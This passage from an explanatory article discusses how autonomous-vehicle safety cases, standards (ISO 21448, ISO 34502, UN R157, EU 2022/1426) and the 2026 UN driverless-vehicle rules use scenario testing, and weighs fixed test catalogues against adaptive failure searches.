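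A simulator can produce the right total number of crashes while producing too many sideswipes and too few rear-end collisions. Comparing each type of crash separately would reveal these errors, but it requires more miles of driving because each type is rarer than crashes overall. Failures that seldom lead to a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or driving into a flooded lane, have to be counted separately. To compare Waymo with human drivers on these failures, an evaluator would have to know how often people do the same things.

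## How developers and regulators use scenario searches

Developers often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated domain. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the safety of automated driving, describes one (ISO, 2025). A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk on these highways". Narrower claims support it, and each rests on evidence such as test results, traffic data or audits. Aurora, which began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025, divides its top claim into five: that the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy.

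### Where each result fits in the argument

Suppose the developer of the car in the invented cut-in example claims that the car avoids every collision a careful driver would avoid. A single crash that a careful driver would have avoided refutes this claim, but it does not refute the claim that cut-ins cause at most two crashes per million miles, which allows for some crashes. After engineers fix the fault, they can rerun the scenario on every later version. If the car avoids the crash, that supports the narrow claim that this fault has not returned.

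A ranked list of failures supports the claim that the developer looked for hazards and repaired the worst ones first. The developer then has to justify in the safety case where it stopped making repairs. If it fixed every failure mode with a crash rate above one per 10 million miles and accepted the rest, a reviewer can ask for the combined crash rate of the accepted modes.

A failure rate can support a claim that the car meets the limit of two crashes per million miles only when combined with traffic data. The car crashes in 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of cut-ins. If it meets one cut-in every 10 miles, it crashes 1.4 times per million miles, within the limit. If gaps vary by 7 m instead of 6 m, the same car crashes 11 times per million miles and exceeds the limit. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the base distribution is accurate, and also that the simulator is.

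A local robustness proof, such as the one for cut-ins close to 12 m and 6 m/s, needs a correct braking model but no traffic data. It can support a claim about the braking function, but it covers so few cut-ins that it adds almost nothing to an estimate of the crash rate.

### Hazards when nothing is broken

ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics, covers faults such as a dead sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. OpenPilot's crash in direct sunlight falls under ISO 21448 because neither the camera nor the planner had broken down.

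ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Falsification moves a scenario from the unknown hazardous group to the known one, where engineers can work on it. The number of failures found does not show how many remain unknown. If 3,000 drives drawn at random from real conditions contain no unfamiliar hazard, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of drives contain one. A search that picks dangerous scenarios does not give this assurance unless the tester corrects for how it picked them.

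ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a process for scenario-based safety evaluation. It says an automated driving system should avoid collisions in scenarios that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To apply this criterion, someone has to decide how rare a scenario can be and still count as foreseeable, and what a competent driver could have prevented.

UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, answers the second question for cut-ins with a formula. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other vehicle enters the lane, is longer than

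v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the closing speed. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Multiplying by v turns this into a gap of v²/12 + 0.35v. The invented car needs v²/12 + 0.5v because it reacts more slowly. At a closing speed of 9 m/s, the rule requires it to cope with any gap above 9.9 m, but it crashes below 11.25 m. A crash at 10.5 m breaks the rule and one at 9.5 m does not. Under the invented base distribution, roughly half of the car's crashes would break it, assuming that the other car was visible for long enough.

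### The European Union's rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and automated valet parking. Manufacturers must document how they selected three kinds of scenario:

- nominal scenarios, which are foreseeable and not critical;
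- critical scenarios, which lead to emergency operation;
- failure scenarios, in which a component of the system or vehicle fails.

The last term differs from "failing scenario" in the research literature, which can refer to a scenario in which all components may be working. The definition of critical scenarios includes "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". A search for the most likely failure would rank such conditions last, so it cannot supply all the evidence the regulation requires.

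The regulation also sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use, and criteria for assessing results from simulation. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Because this definition compares rates, passing a list of tests cannot by itself show that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.

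The annexes to the 2022 text give an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but manufacturers may justify another measure. At 25 miles per hour, this is one death per 250 million miles, compared with one per 92 million miles for American drivers in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a fatal crash. That is nearly three times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026.

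### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum voted twice because countries belong to two overlapping treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision.

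The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in late 2026. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The version for the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no direct legal force. Each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says a country that decides it cannot do so must give the forum its reasons.

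The draft that NHTSA published for comment requires a safety case, a safety management system, an account of how the manufacturer tested the vehicle, and monitoring after release. A co-chair of the drafting group said in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

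Authorities can still run their own confirmatory tests. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanatory text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that would let the assessor choose scenarios after considering the system's description and the claims in its safety case. The tests could be virtual, and could fall inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. Two systems could therefore be given different tests, but the proposal does not require the assessor to use the result of one test to choose the next.

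The standard of comparison is a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers explain how they apply this concept, without treating any one approach as better by default. One developer might use a braking formula and another a statistical model of attentive drivers, so they could reach different conclusions about whether the same crash was preventable. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

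Monitoring after release also depends on the choice of safety measure. In October 2026 the European Commission reported a test of two measures on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The test scored how well each measure separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.832 means that, for a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, time to collision ranks the crash as more dangerous 83% of the time. This is useful for spotting trends in a fleet, but it leaves many errors in individual cases.

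None of these standards and regulations appears to require an adaptive search, a stated base distribution or a fixed numerical failure rate. A developer can use all three in a safety case, but can also base the case on a catalogue of tests and a record of road driving. The EU regulation comes closest to requiring them, because it includes scenario parameters and an indicative death rate.

### The United States and China

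In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves a driving system before release. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on safety cases, advanced testing methods, work zones and interactions with emergency responders. The last two topics match problems that led to Waymo's recalls. NHTSA plans to take comments until July 2027.

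California issues its own permits for autonomous vehicles. Its 2018 deployment rules required the manufacturer to certify that it had tested the vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe for public roads. The rules did not prescribe a method of searching for failures.

China has chosen more standardised tests. Its mandatory national standard, which was complete and awaiting approval in June 2026, includes standardised test scenarios, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), an article on the state-run site China.org.cn.

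### What developers say they do

In 2020 Waymo described testing its cars in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. After a release, it monitors whether the cars meet the metrics it used to approve the release, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. In 2025 Waymo published a fuller set of criteria for approving new software, including collision-avoidance tests, predicted collision risk, compliance with traffic rules, and interactions with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo therefore bases release decisions on both a set of scenarios and an estimated collision rate.

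In the collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares its system with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the road. This is a demanding comparison if the model is accurate, since many real drivers are tired or distracted.

In February 2026 Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera and lidar data for scenes that Waymo's cars have not recorded. Developers can use such a simulator to test a driving system on a flooded street without driving a car into one, but not to estimate how often streets flood.

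All of this comes from Waymo, which chose, ran and scored the scenarios itself. The IIHS comparison is an outside check on crash rates, and the recalls revealed failures that had got through the release process. Both concern cars already on the road, so neither can confirm that a new version is ready.

Torc Robotics let Warner and colleagues run their searches on its truck planner. The joint experiment succeeded, but it does not show that Torc uses such searches to decide when its trucks are ready.

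### A fixed catalogue or an adaptive search

A fixed catalogue of scenarios gives every system the same test, so an authority can compare two companies, or two versions of one company's software. Anyone with the same simulator can reproduce the results. A manufacturer also knows in advance what it has to pass, which matters when a failed test keeps a product off the market. The catalogue can include situations that a search over positions and speeds would never produce, such as a school bus with flashing lights.

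But developers can tune a car to pass a known catalogue. Suppose an authority publishes 100 cut-ins with gaps between 8 and 20 m. The developer of the invented car can adjust the car's braking until it passes all 100, without fixing the fault that makes it lose track of cars beyond 55 m. Drawing new gaps from the same range on the day of the test prevents memorisation but still misses that fault. The AdvSim tests showed a related weakness, since scenes built to make one driving system fail were often harmless to another.

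An adaptive search targets each system's own weaknesses. A developer can prepare for it by running the same search privately and fixing the failures it finds, but the search then moves on to others. The developer therefore has to fix more problems than it would to prepare for a published list of scenarios, which makes the system safer.

Search results are hard to compare between systems. If a search finds 30 failures in one system and 10 in another, the second may be safer, or the search may have worked badly on it, as it did in the truck tests with some solver settings. An authority could require the same search program, settings and number of runs for every system, but those settings might still suit one system better than another.

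Importance sampling can be used to compare systems tested on different scenarios, if both testers use the same base distribution, simulator and definition of failure, and neither sampler misses a whole failure mode. Current rules leave the choice of base distribution to the developer, so the testers would have to agree on one.

Authorities can also combine the two kinds of test. A French position paper on validation, published by the research institute IRT SystemX (2020), recommended predefined standard tests together with tests specific to each use case. The UN's confirmatory tests allow for both. An assessor could run a common catalogue first and use the remaining time to search for failures related to the weakest claims in the safety case. After a software update, the catalogue can stay the same, but the assessor has to repeat the search because the new version may fail in scenarios that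 the old one handled.
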